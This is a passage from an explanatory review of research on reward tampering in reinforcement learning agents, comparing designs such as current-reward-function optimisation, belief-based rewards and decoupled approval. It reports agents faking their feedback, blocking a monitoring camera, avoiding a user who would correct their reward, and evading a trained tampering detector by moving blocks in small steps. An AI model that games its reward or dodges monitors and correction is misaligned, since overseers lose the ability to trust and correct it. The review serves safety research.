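The sum runs over the possible outcomes s and the possible descriptions u of the designer's values. B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to that outcome, C(u) is the probability that the description is correct, and u(s) is the value of the outcome under that description. The observed reward no longer appears in the sum, so the agent gains nothing by altering it.

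The proof assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is working, and that at least one action passes. It covers an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward. The test can also miss a broken sensor, because both descriptions of the designer predict a reward of 0 in a neutral position, so a sensor stuck at 0 would pass there. Everitt and Hutter argue that an agent with nothing to gain from breaking its sensor is unlikely to do so by accident.

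In a simulation with 20 states, some of which distorted the reward, the ordinary agent always chose a state with the highest fake reward. With most settings, the test left the agent with this design only undistorted states to choose from. The simulation included just ten possible descriptions of the designer's values, and two states known to be undistorted were enough to make the predictions consistent. How to do this for an agent with realistic beliefs about human values remains an open question.

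### Judging plans by the current reward function

A simpler way to discourage an agent from rewriting its reward function is to have it judge every plan by its current one. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace the idea to Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs. The agent predicts future states and scores them all with its current function, whereas an ordinary agent scores each state with whatever function will be in place by then.

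Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each diamond it delivers and −1 for each rock. It could deliver one diamond, or it could change its reward function so that rocks also earn 1 and then deliver one diamond and three rocks. The second plan would earn 4 under the new function but −2 under the current one, so an agent that judges plans by its current function has no reason to choose it.

A difficulty arises when the designer wants to correct the function. In one of the grids Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent's function mistakenly rewards rocks, and walking past the user corrects it. What the agent does depends on how it predicts its own future behaviour:

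- If it predicts that a correction would make it collect diamonds later, it will avoid the user, because diamonds are worthless by its current standard. It then collects rocks.
- If it plans as though it will always follow its current function, it has no reason to avoid or seek the correction. It passes the user, accepts the new function and collects diamonds.

The version that ignores future changes to its reward function is easier to correct, but the other better protects its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues suggest that common algorithms may already differ in this way, with Q-learning naturally ignoring such changes.

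Both versions need a reward function that scores the state of the world and has no direct effect on it. The second condition could fail if other people can inspect the function, since an agent might then change the function to convince them that the agent will cooperate. An agent that takes future changes into account also needs a function that carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might change the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

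Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't prevent input tampering. If the function counts diamonds in a camera image, it will also count pictures of diamonds taped to the lens. Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's solution, which is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that taped up the pictures would believe that they are pictures. Similarly, an agent standing in the bucket in the tomato garden could remember that the plants were dry a moment ago.

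A reward function based on the agent's beliefs has to read those beliefs correctly. In a neural network, they are long, unlabeled lists of numbers. One network might represent 90% confidence in an outcome as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a function designed for the first would reward the wrong belief in the second. If the function misreads some beliefs and rewards them by mistake, the agent may learn to hold them. The agent must also sometimes be able to find out whether it has succeeded, because its beliefs can't contain information it never had.

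The reward could instead depend on the agent's entire history of observations and actions. Everitt and colleagues prove that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a reward based on the history can always encourage that policy. Their proof uses a function that rewards the agent only for following that exact policy. A designer who could write such a function would already know the policy, so the agent wouldn't need to learn it.

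Another option is to use the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a harmless default policy. The agent then can't gain by manipulating the user, because the manipulation wouldn't have happened under the default. It may still have reason to find out what the user would have chosen, possibly by unpleasant means such as interrogation. These results concern what an ideal agent would have reason to do, and Everitt and colleagues leave building and testing practical versions to future work.

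### Approval for actions not taken

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained agents using decoupled approval. A supervisor rates how good an action would be, including its long-term effects, and the agent learns to choose highly rated actions without planning ahead itself. At each step, the agent independently draws two actions from its policy, performs one, and asks for a rating of the other.

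Suppose working deserves a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. The agent currently does each half of the time:

| What the supervisor rates | Average rating of working | Average rating of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The action the agent performs | 1 | 10 |
| A separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

When the rating is for the action performed, tampering always inflates its own rating. When the rated action is separate from the performed one, tampering raises the ratings of both tampering and working by an average of 5, so working stays ahead by 1. In policy gradient learning, which adjusts the policy directly, only the differences between ratings matter on average. Uesato and colleagues proved that the average update is therefore the same as it would be without tampering. This is stronger than a guarantee about the best policy because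 it applies to each learning step.

The proof assumes that the supervisor's ratings are accurate and that tampering changes all ratings by the same amount. If tampering instead adds 10 only to ratings of tampering, the averages in the example become 1 for working and 5 for tampering, and the agent learns to tamper. But if the agent tampers on only 5% of steps, the average rating of tampering is 0.5, so it learns to work. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the method may still help under weaker assumptions if tampering is rare enough.

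They tested the method in a three-dimensional simulation where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could change its feedback by moving a block. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
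| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the blocks could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupling lowered the policy-gradient agent's rate to this level.

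Most of the improvement over ordinary reward came without decoupling. Since agents that learned from approval didn't plan ahead, they had no reason to seek out the blocks and tampered only when they happened to pass them. They also had better information, because the simulated supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, and its ratings showed directly which actions were good. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never performed, and training took about 100 million steps.

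The researchers trained a network to detect tampering. They subtracted a penalty from the reward when it detected tampering, and ended the episode if it put the probability of tampering above 50%. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. By contrast, Metoyer's penalty for pressing the button worked without a detector, because the software registered every press.

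*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines a related method that combines far-sighted approval with a short planning horizon. In a small grid, an agent is supposed to put a box in a hole, but it can also block the camera that monitors it and then score twice. In data released by the method's original developers, an ordinary agent did this 91.5% of the time. An agent with perfect approval never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

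Perfect approval is rarely available, so Heath replaced it with ratings from trained classifiers. The best resulting agent never blocked the camera and scored twice, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents. An agent with so little training may not have learned to block the camera, so this is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe. The original developers expect the protection to weaken as approval depends more on the agent's results. If the supervisor approves of whatever produces a good camera image, blocking the camera could earn approval.

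### Which design addresses which problem?

The table assumes that each design's conditions hold and that the agent learns the best policy for its reward. "Altered reward" means changing the reward function or the feedback it produces.

| Design | Random input | Faked input | Altered reward | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-progress reward | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Homeostatic reward | Caps the gain | Caps the gain | No | Caps the gain |
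| Price per use | Known actions only | Known actions only | Known actions only | Known actions only |
| Hormetic alignment | Limits the rate | No | No | Limits the rate |
| Potential-based shaping | For the bonus only | For the bonus only | No | For the bonus only |
| Value reinforcement learning | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Current reward function | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reward based on beliefs | No | Yes | No | No |
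| Decoupled approval | Depends on the supervisor | Partly | Yes | Depends on the supervisor |

Several designs protect a reward without making it a good one. A curious agent that judges plans by its current reward function will still watch a noisy TV, because that function rewards prediction errors. Value reinforcement learning only partly addresses faked input, because it assumes that the person or program issuing the reward sees the true state of the world. If the agent shows a chess judge a fake board, even an honest judge will give the wrong verdict. Decoupled approval has the same weakness, since its proof assumes accurate ratings.

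Designers can combine some of these ideas. Everitt and colleagues show that a reward based on beliefs is compatible with planning that ignores changes to the reward function. Together, the two would address faked input and altered rewards. Designers could also add a shaped curiosity bonus to help the agent explore. But the combination would still depend on the agent finding the best policy, and Metoyer's agents failed to find theirs in an 8-by-8 grid.
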